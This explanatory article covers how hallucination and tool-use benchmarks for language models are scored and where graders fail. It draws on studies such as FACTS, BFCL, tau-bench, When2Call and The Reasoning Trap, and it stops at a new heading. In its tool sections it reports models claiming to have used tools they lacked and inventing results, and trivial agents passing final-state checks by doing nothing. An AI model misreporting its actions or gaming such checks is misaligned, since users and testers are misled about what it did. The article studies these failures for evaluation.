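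Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem when wrong answers are penalized. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. That answer may be true but not match the answer key. The best response may be to ask which kind of phone the person means, but on AA-Omniscience, a reply that asks for more context counts as not attempted and earns no points.

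An error in the answer key has the same effect. A correct answer marked wrong loses one point under binary grading and ten with a penalty of 9. If 1% of the keys in a 3,000-question test were wrong and a model answered those 30 questions correctly, its score out of 100 would fall by 1 point under binary grading and by 10 with the penalty. Tests with high confidence targets therefore need unusually few faulty questions. Some questions in the first version had faults, as the corrections in version 1.1 show, but Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many.

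It is also unclear how well models follow a stated target. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models are behaviourally calibrated. The first results of AA-Omniscience weren't encouraging. The prompt told every model that abstaining was better than being wrong, but only one of the 36 attempted fewer than 65% of the questions. DeepSeek-V3 also invented three birthdays for Kalai when told to answer only if it knew. However, neither prompt gave a numerical target, and these models date from 2025 or earlier.

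The newest results don't show whether Fable judges well when to answer. Among the questions it answered fully right or wrong, it was right 87% of the time, above the target of 0.5 that the net score implies. But that average could hide many bad guesses. In every 100 questions, Fable might have been certain of 75 answers and guessed on another 16, with only 4 of the guesses right. That would still give 79 right and 12 wrong, even if every guess fell below the target. Only a test that varies the stated target could distinguish this from good judgement.

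## How is hallucination tested against a supplied text?

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model's answers are true. When the refund assistant has an order record in its prompt, the tester can instead check whether the record supports each claim the assistant makes, regardless of whether the claim is true.

Suppose the record gives only the blender's price and delivery date. A customer asks for a summary of the order, and the assistant replies that the blender cost 59 dollars, arrived on 12 November and has a two-year guarantee. The guarantee is real and appeared in the model's training data, but the claim still fails the test because the record doesn't support it.

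The rule is strict because a reader of the reply can't tell a remembered fact from an invented one. Under the same rule, if a clerk had mistyped the delivery date as 2 November, an assistant that repeated the wrong date would pass. A claim doesn't have to appear word for word in the text. If the customer's message is dated 20 November, the assistant can say that the message came eight days after the delivery.

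*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule strictly and bars a model from using outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations, follows the more lenient *HalluLens* definition, which also accepts support from the model's training, so the guarantee could pass. The choice matters when comparing results because the verdict on a summary can depend on whether it is checked against the source alone or also against outside knowledge, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out.

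### Scoring claim by claim

The usual first step is to split the answer into claims small enough to check one at a time. A person or a judge model then compares each claim with the source and labels it.

| Claim in the reply | Order record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The blender cost 59 dollars | 59.00 | Supported |
| It arrived on 2 October | 12 November | Contradicted |
| The courier left it with a neighbour | No entry | Absent |

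One claim in three has support, so this reply scores 33%. The tester then either averages these scores over all the replies or reports the share of replies with no unsupported claims. The two results can differ widely. If a model made twenty claims in every reply and invented one of them, it would score 95% by the first method and 0% by the second, so its hallucination rate could be reported as 5% or 100%.

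Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, report both rates for long legal answers. They used 317 expert-checked questions about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. Each of the eight systems they compared paired a language model with one of two retrieval programs: BM25, which matches words, or E5, which matches meaning. These are some of the results for the 149 GDPR questions:

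| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

The top two systems have the same share of answers containing a hallucination, but one has twice the other's rate of hallucinated claims. GPT-5 wrote much longer answers with BM25, so each had more chances of containing an error. Half of its 30 faulty answers contained just one hallucinated claim. Scoring by answer favours short replies, while scoring by claim lets a model lower its rate by adding easy, correct statements. A lawyer who will rely on every sentence should probably look at the answer rate, but someone correcting the drafts may care more about the number of hallucinated claims.

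The claim rate also depends on which model splits the text into claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22 claims per article and Gemma-27b extracted 14. One invented claim would be 4.5% of 22 claims but 7.1% of 14.

Das and colleagues also tried to separate claims that contradict the supplied text from claims that are absent from it, because a contradicted claim misstates the law while an absent one may be true. Their figures are hard to interpret because, for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the contradiction rate is 6.1% and the hallucination rate is only 1.2%, even though contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated ones. The two rates presumably come from different comparisons. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, found that unsupported claims were the main failure in 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o,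 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Google's FACTS suite

In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer wrong. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, about half of them private. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. In one, the user requests a summary of a French hospital's study of pregnancy after 40.

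A model could score well on such a test by giving answers that contain almost no information. Asked why a company's revenue fell, it might reply that "the company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report supports that, but the reply gives no reasons. Judge models therefore also check whether the answer meets the request, and an evasive answer counts as wrong.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines an updated version of FACTS Grounding with three other tests. One has 2,104 questions to answer from memory, another has 1,884 to answer with a web search tool, and the last has about 1,500 questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four test scores.

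| Model | Supplied document | Memory | Search | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro was far better than its predecessor at recalling and finding facts, but about five points worse at sticking to a supplied document. A company that chose it for its overall score would have picked the weaker model for summarising contracts.

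All four models scored higher with search than from memory, by between 0.7 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42.6 points (Claude 4.5 Opus). This gap doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different questions. The memory test includes only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. The search test excludes questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and many of those left require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. To measure what search adds, a tester would have to ask the same questions with and without it.

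By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the public leaderboard with an average of 67.7%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmarks. The model scored 78.9% from memory and 85.6% with search. Both scores are higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, yet the average is about a point lower. If the average still covers the same four tests, the document and image scores must have fallen by about nine points combined, unless the grading changed. All of these models are now at least a generation old. Google does not always report the suite for its own models. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card from May, has no FACTS score.

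### How accurate are the judges?

FACTS Grounding averages the verdicts of two judge models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose them, Cheng and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The percentages they published imply that the human raters found 252 answers fully supported and 68 not, and that the two judges did as follows:

| Judge | Unsupported answers caught, of 68 | Supported answers wrongly rejected, of 252 | Share of all answers passed |
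|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| Human raters | 68 | 0 | 79% |

*Precision* is the share of a judge's flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of the real faults that it flags. GPT-5 flagged 115 answers, 46 of them correctly, so its precision was 0.40. Its recall was 46/68, or 0.68. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

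F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they differ widely, so a judge can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case. On unsupported answers, GPT-5's F1 was 0.50 and Gemini's was 0.46. The researchers ranked judges by the average of this F1 and the F1 for supported answers, and these two ranked highest.

Averaging the two judges on these 320 answers would give a pass rate of about 70%, while the human raters passed 79%. Cheng and colleagues give margins of error of only about two points for most grounding scores. A ranking can still be right despite a nine-point error if the judges are equally wrong about every model, but they may not be. Language models tend to favour their own output, which is why the suite uses judges from two companies. That should limit any favouritism between Google and OpenAI, but it doesn't help Anthropic or xAI,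 which have no judge on the panel.

The judge's verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. In the original tests by Jacovi and colleagues, GPT-4o passed 98% of the unsupported answers with one prompt and 18% with another. The stricter prompt also made it reject 39% of the supported answers.

### One man's biography

Human raters also make mistakes, and reference works contain errors. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus avoided both problems by asking models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marking the replies himself. The models had no document to work from, but he knows his own life well enough to settle every claim.

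Some models named the wrong university for his doctorate and invented awards and an interest in photography. Grok 4 made at least nine errors and GPT-5.1 made two, while 13 models made none. (The abstract counts 29 models, but the full table lists 33.) Counting errors favours brief replies, and the longest reply was eight times as long as the shortest. Qwen3-235B wrote no biography and replied, correctly, that there was no widely known person of that name.

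Monperrus then tested whether five judge models could find the same errors. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.875, for an F1 of 0.93. GPT-5.2 had the same recall but many more false alarms, which lowered its F1 to 0.74. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of only 0.29.

The judges scored an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.50 on FACTS, but they had an easier job. Monperrus gave them a list of every false statement he had found in any model's reply, and they only had to spot which ones appeared in the text. They couldn't have caught a false statement that wasn't on the list. Gemini 3 Pro itself made four errors when it wrote his biography, so it evidently couldn't have supplied the list from memory. The result supports using a judge to repeat a check that a person has already done, but it doesn't show that a judge can replace that person.

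### How judge errors distort a low rate

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of judges. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol against five *decision models*, which return a verdict and a probability instead of writing text. The 9,852 test items came from six datasets and covered five types of hallucination. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items caught and the share of clean items passed, so guessing scores 50%.

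| Type of hallucination | GPT-6 Sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 81.6% | 78.9% |
| Invents facts or overclaims | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| Breaks an explicit instruction | 78.9% | 71.1% |

GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model tied on supplied text but tended to make opposite errors. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% of the faulty answers but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones. Perplexity's model, which costs less than 1% as much to run on this task, missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. It caught 96% of answers with three or more marked faults but only 57% of those with one, the case where a long answer most needs checking.

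A judge's stated confidence is of limited use for finding its mistakes. Across the five types, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of 90% or higher for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

False alarms do most damage when hallucinations are rare. Let $\pi$ be the true share of faulty answers, $m$ the share of faulty answers that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of clean answers that it flags. The measured rate is

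$$\text{measured rate} = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

The error rates that Liu and colleagues found for supplied text give these results:

| True rate | Measured by GPT-6 Sol | Measured by Perplexity's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 30.1% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 31.4% | 5.8% |
| 35% | 51.7% | 26.1% |

A developer who cut hallucinations from 4% to 2% would see GPT-6 Sol's figure fall by just over one point, from 31.4% to 30.1%. At a true rate of 2%, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. (Some of its false alarms may be real faults that the dataset's annotators missed, in which case the distortion is smaller.)

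If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

With Perplexity's model, the correction turns a measured 4.5% back into the true 2%. But if the false alarm rate on the tester's own documents were 4.2% instead of 3.2%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of about 0.5%. When the true rate is low, an error of one point in $f$ can badly distort the estimate, so error rates from another dataset are a poor basis for the correction.

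A safer approach is to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, including claims it accepted. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, did this for answers about European heart guidelines. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines. On inspection, 284 were real hallucinations, 235 were the judge's own mistakes, and 87 came from differences between sources or versions of a guideline. A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Based on this review, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

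Suppose a judge with that record flags 100 claims out of 1,000. About 47 of those would be real hallucinations, and the 900 accepted claims would contain about 29 more. The true hallucination rate would then be about 7.6%, rather than the 10% the judge flagged. The interval for accepted claims alone widens that estimate to a range of about 5% to 11%. To narrow the range, the tester would have to check more of the accepted claims, which nobody would otherwise review.

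## How do tests score tool calls and tasks done with tools?

A tool call is easier to grade than a paragraph of prose because a program can compare its name and arguments with an answer key, so the tester may not need a judge model. Testers can match the call against accepted answers, run it and compare the result, or let the model finish the whole task and compare the final database with the required one, but each method misses something.

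### Matching the call against a key

Suppose the refund assistant has found order 48213 and must now pay the customer back. The shop's refund tool requires an order number (text) and an amount (a decimal number), and it accepts an optional reason (text). The tester's key holds the accepted values for each argument:

| Argument | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| `order_id` | "48213" |
| `amount` | 59.0 |
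| `reason` | "damaged", "arrived damaged", or left out |

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at the University of California launched in 2024, grades calls like this by *syntax-tree matching*. A checker converts the model's text into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that separates the function's name from its arguments, so the order of the arguments makes no difference. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the method easily scales to thousands of functions. The functions don't have to exist as working software.

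Imagine that the model writes this call:

```
issue_refund(amount=59, order_id="48213", reason="damaged.")
```

*BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated guide that warns of possible errors, describes the checks roughly as follows:

1. The function's name must match. It does.
2. Every required argument must be present, and the call must not contain any argument that the tool's definition lacks. This call passes.
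3. Each value must have the right type. The model wrote a whole number where the tool expects a decimal, but the checker allows that.
4. Each value must be on the list of accepted answers. The checker ignores spaces and common punctuation in text, so "damaged." counts as "damaged".

The call passes, as it should. But if the model gives the reason as "broken on arrival", the call fails the last check, even though the phrase means the same thing and the shop would pay the same refund. *Switchcraft* (2026) documents that BFCL's checker also rejected correct calls with nested arguments, such as a list inside a record.

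A lenient checker can also pass a bad call. The checker would accept "48 213" as the order number because it ignores the space, but the shop's database might not find the order.

### Running the call

A tester can avoid some of these problems by running the call. One BFCL item reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, part of a test library from the UK's AI Security Institute, has this reference call:

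```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

The call calculates the chance of exactly 5 successes in 20 tries, each with a 60% chance of success, which is about 0.0013. A model could also count failures, with `k=15` and `p=0.4`, and get the same number (apart from rounding). Syntax-tree matching would reject this second call unless the answer key listed it, while a comparison of results could accept it.

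A wrong call can return the right result. If a tool reports only whether an order qualifies for a refund, another customer's order number may well produce the same "yes". Results also change over time, so an answer key that contains today's exchange rate may be wrong tomorrow. Testers also have to build simulated software for calls that change something, so that the benchmark doesn't issue real refunds.

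### How BFCL grew

BFCL began with single-turn requests and later added longer tasks. The dates below come from G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's documentation, and the item counts come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. The weights come from the AI-generated guide, which attributes them to BFCL's source code.

| Part of version 4 | Added | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn requests written by experts ("non-live") | February 2024 | 1,150 | 10% |
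| Single-turn requests contributed by users ("live") | August 2024 | 1,351 | 10% |
| Requests that none of the available tools fits | February and August 2024 | 1,124 | 10% |
| Multi-turn tasks | September 2024 | 800 | 30% |
| Web search and memory | July 2025 | 665 | 40% |

Another 16 items test whether a model calls a tool when one is relevant. Single-turn calls make up about half the items but only a fifth of the score, while web search and memory make up 13% of the items and two fifths of the score.

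In the multi-turn tasks, a model works with simulated software such as a file system, a social media account or a support desk, typically for 3 to 10 turns (*RC-GRPO*, 2026). After every turn, the grader compares the software's state and the model's response with a reference. A single mismatch fails the whole task (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026). This is stricter than checking only the final state, because a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it can still fail.

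Version 4 added web search questions that require several steps, with and without text snippets in the search results. It also tests whether a model can save information and find it later, using three kinds of memory: named entries, a store searched by meaning, and a running summary. A format sensitivity test checks whether a model copes when the format of its instructions or calls changes, but it does not count toward the total score.

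Patil and colleagues found that the best models of the time excelled at single-turn calls but struggled with memory, long tasks and decisions that had to adapt along the way. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports the same gap in an October 2026 run of version 4 on a small model, which scored 88.0% on the non-live requests and 76.2% on the live ones, but only 21.9% on multi-turn tasks. A small model's results are weak evidence about today's strongest models. The single-turn scores may also be too high, since *STAR* (2026) warns that models trained on public data may have already seen the oldest questions.

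Researchers still use version 4, but it matters who produced a score. Anyone can install the official package and run the test, and many published figures come from the people who built the system under test. According to the package's documentation, PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the overall score counts any skipped category as zero. The researchers who tested the small model skipped web search and memory, and sensibly reported no overall score. With the weights above, the package would have given the model about 31%, although it averaged about 52% on the parts it took.

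Some teams also correct the grader's results. *Forethought* (2026) reports scores after human reviewers re-examined the failures of every system in its comparison and reversed those they blamed on the scoring. Because they reviewed only failures, the corrections could raise a score but never lower it. The paper also doesn't claim that the reviewers were independent of the system's developers.

### Checking the final state

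Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, created *τ-bench*, which simulates conversations like those at a refund desk. A language model plays the customer, and the model under test has a set of tools and a written policy. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the required final state.

For the blender, the required state would contain one new refund of 59 dollars for order 48213. Any valid series of calls that produces that state passes, whereas matching may reject a valid call because the tester didn't think of it.

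Sierra has extended the test several times. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools, so the assistant may have to talk the customer through fixing their phone. In the airline and retail domains, the assistant must leave the database in the right state and tell the customer certain facts, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). In 2026 Sierra released τ³-Bench, which corrected older tasks and added voice conversations and a banking domain. In banking, the assistant has to search 698 documents for the rules and products that apply, while talking to the customer and using its tools.

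The older domains no longer separate the best models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* marks τ²-bench as saturated, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Banking has been much harder. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 24.74% of its tasks, and Liu (2026) reproduced that figure in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* by regrading the saved conversations. The best banking score rose from 25.5% when the tasks came out in March 2026 to 37.4% by mid-May, before the release of the strongest models of late 2026.

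The software's maintainers warn against comparing those scores with results from the newest release, 2.0.0, which they list separately. Even a small update can change the ranking. Liu found that an announced correction to the banking grader moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries.

Sierra maintains the official leaderboard, but Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, warns that companies also quote scores from their own runs, with different prompts and tool definitions. An outside run can help show how much that matters. Inspect Evals tested GPT-5 on τ²-bench with one attempt per task, while the leaderboard used four:

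| Domain | Inspect Evals | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% | 95.8% |

The results agree fairly well. The largest gap, 4.5 points on the airline tasks, is smaller than that run's standard error of 7.1 points. A similar gap between two models on a single run would therefore be weak evidence that one was better.

### How a final-state check goes wrong

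In some tasks, the correct final state is the same as the starting state. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the assistant should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An assistant that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a program that ended every conversation immediately would pass 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

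The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies. Such faults can make a perfect score impossible. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, repaired faulty tasks, and strong models then scored substantially higher on them.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the full records of 496 test runs and decided whether the model had succeeded. They disagreed with the official grade on 11 of 112 tasks from τ²-bench and 40 of 200 from BFCL version 4.

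In one of the τ²-bench tasks, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. (The paper files this task under retail, although it concerns flights.) The model made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the right state and correctly replied that the other flights cost 708 dollars. It failed because the grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the model transferred the customer to a human without starting either return. The model passed because the database was unchanged, as the answer key required.

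Having a judge model score the whole task doesn't necessarily help. The experts disagreed with 29 of 95 verdicts on LiveMCPBench, which uses one, and 23 repeated runs with the same setup produced scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that variation came from the model under test rather than the judge. These error rates are a rough guide because the audit used only one model per benchmark and its researchers were also presenting a competing benchmark.

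A grader may also fail to run. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, models scored 13 points lower in the general harness. Liu traced the gap to the grader, which starts only when a conversation formally ends. The general harness often stopped without formally ending the conversation, so HAL graded only 51% of that harness's conversations and recorded the rest as failures.

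When Liu graded the missing conversations, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, matching the other harness. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, which a model can also pass by doing nothing. But in 23 of the newly passed conversations, the model had made a required change and received no credit for it. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem and added a warning, but by early November 2026 they hadn't changed the published scores.

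### The chance of succeeding every time

A shop receives the same kind of request over and over, so an assistant that usually gets it right may still cause regular trouble. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{pass}^k = \underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{k} = p^k$$

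If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that eight in a row succeed (pass^8) is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Pass^k falls as k grows, whereas pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises.

Tasks differ in difficulty. If a test has $M$ tasks and the model succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the result for the whole test is the average

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k$$

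Counting a task as passed only if the model succeeds on every attempt can separate two models with the same average. Suppose one model always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while a second has a 90% chance on every task. Both average 90% on a single attempt, but when all eight of eight attempts must succeed, the first still scores 90% and the second scores 43%. A developer could send the tasks the first model always fails to a human, but could not predict which of the second model's attempts will fail.

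In practice, $p_i$ is unknown and the tester has only $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeeded. The usual estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.50. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

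In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks. Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, a model that can phrase its requests differently each time. A high pass^k doesn't guarantee good work either. The program that ends every conversation immediately does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any $k$.

### What a pass can still hide

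A model can pass these tests and still behave badly, even when every tool works and the customer supplies all the necessary details. For example, a final-state check can miss that the assistant opened records it had no reason to open, as with the stranger's toaster order.

The check on what the customer hears is also one-sided, because it only looks for required facts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a program that prints all the data it can find and passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, slightly more than the program that did nothing. A false claim added to an otherwise correct reply could pass in the same way.

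A breach of policy can also fail to show up in the final database. Suppose the shop requires the assistant to get the customer's agreement before it issues a refund. If the assistant skips that step and the customer would have agreed, the final database is the same as if the assistant had asked.

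## How do tests catch invented tools, arguments and results?

Testers recreate problems that occur in real use to see whether a model makes something up. They remove the tool a request needs, leave out a required detail such as a customer's order number, or make the tool fail. They can also leave everything working and compare the model's reply with what the tool returned.

### When no tool fits the request

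When2Call, the test by Ross and colleagues, distinguishes four behaviours: calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, admitting that the available tools can't answer the question, and answering directly. Every question depends on something like live information or a private database, so a direct answer is always a hallucination.

The researchers started with requests that people had written for BFCL, each with its tool definitions and a correct call. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, helped turn each request into up to three test items. One keeps the original request, so the model being tested should make the call. Another leaves out a detail the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. The last replaces the request with a related one the tool can't handle. For example, a model that can search only student records might get a question about grades. That mismatch is harder to notice than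 most in BFCL, where the tools often have nothing to do with the question.

The test has 3,652 items. The right response is a tool call in 1,295 of them, a follow-up question in 1,062 and a statement that the model can't answer in the other 1,295. In 258 items the model has no tools, yet Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call in 67% of these and Llama 3.1 70B in 57%. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 72B both chose one in 23%.

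These percentages come from a choice among four ready-made replies. They show how often Llama assigned a higher probability to a written-out tool call than to the alternatives, which doesn't mean it would write one itself two times out of three. GPT-4o wrote its own replies and had a rate of 26%, but only 18 of its questions had no tools.

Ross and colleagues also tried to correct the fault by training small models on pairs of replies to the same question, one right and one wrong, so that the right one became more likely. To keep the models from becoming too cautious, they included pairs where the right reply was a tool call and the wrong one was a faulty version of that call.

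| Model | Chose a call with no tools | Ordinary BFCL calls correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model, usual tool training | 16% | 57.9% |
| 4B model, with paired replies | 1.9% | 54.0% |
| 8B model, usual tool training | 19% | 62.2% |
| 8B model, with paired replies | 1.2% | 62.5% |

The 4B model lost about four points of accuracy on ordinary calls, while the 8B model lost nothing.

A model that never calls a tool would get full marks on a test that only takes tools away, and one that always calls a tool would have an advantage if calling were always right. *ToolFailBench* (2026) therefore includes control tasks that need no tool. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B differed by 89 percentage points on these tasks, because the Llama model tends to call a tool even when it doesn't need one. An unneeded tool can also stop a model from answering. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered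 99.8% of 500 questions when it had no tool, but only 65.6% when it had a tool it didn't need. Grok 4.1 Fast answered nearly all of them in both cases.

All the models in When2Call date from 2024 or earlier. Some newer ones handle a missing tool well, at least in the examples Liu and colleagues give in *AgentAbstain*. In a disaster relief task, the researchers removed the tool that checks whether supplies are available and left only the one that requests them. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and gave the user three options, GPT-5.5 pointed out that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to go on. In another task, however, a model told the user that it had no word-counting tool and then carried out the later steps anyway.

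### Does training for reasoning make it worse?

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason more carefully are worse at noticing that a tool is missing. Its test, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two requests for each of 296 tools. One request names the tool, but the model has no tools. The other describes a job without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model wrote the requests, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from general knowledge.

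DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies. A reply fails if it claims to have the missing tool, makes one up, or simply answers the question. It passes if it states that the tool isn't available. When Qwen2.5-7B was supposed to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train that model on tasks that need tools. One version had to reason before each call, and the other called tools directly.

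| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failed with no tool | Failed with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The reasoning version also improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have concluded that the model was better, although it now invented a tool or a result in nine out of ten cases where it had no tools.

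Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to reasoning, since the two training runs differed only in that respect. But the reasoning version also learned far more from its training, as its score shows, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of getting better at tool tasks. Another of their experiments is more persuasive, because training the same model on maths problems, with no tools involved, also raised both failure rates.

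In comparisons between released models, those using reasoning also failed more often, though the effect was usually smaller. The reasoning version of Kimi K2, a very large open model, failed 4.4% of the time with no tool, compared with 1.0% for the standard version. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 21.3% and 15.5%. For Qwen3-8B, switching on reasoning raised the no-tool rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, only four more replies out of 296.

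The researchers tried two remedies on the 7B model that failed 90.2% of the time. Telling it never to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the failure rate to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of honest and invented replies lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The paper calls this trade-off unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from two remedies on one small model. The 8B model that Ross and colleagues trained became far less likely to invent a tool and was just as accurate on ordinary calls, although it hadn't had the same intensive reasoning training.

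### The right tool under an unfamiliar name

A model may also call a tool it has memorized instead of the one it was given. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave four recent models about 1,000 requests, always with a suitable tool in the list. They then renamed that tool, for example from `book_flight` to `trip_reservation`, but kept its description, arguments and everything else the same.

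| Model | Wrong or invented tool, original name | Wrong or invented tool, new name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% |

The models ran with reasoning switched off, so these may not be their best results. The rates also combine calls to tools that don't exist with calls to the wrong tool from the list.

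To find out why a new name matters so much, the researchers took the tool list away from six older models and asked for a call ten times per request. On average, a model gave its most common tool name in 61% to 78% of the attempts. When the real tool had a different name, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly on 18% of the requests where its preference was weakest and 79% of those where it was strongest. These models evidently call tools partly from memory.

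This makes it easy to overestimate how well a fix works. One existing training method, Gorilla, cut Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 22.7% to 13.2% with the original names but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% with the new ones. The four other methods the team tested had the same problem. A shop that names its own tools therefore can't assume a low error rate on a public benchmark will carry over to its tools.

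### When the customer leaves something out

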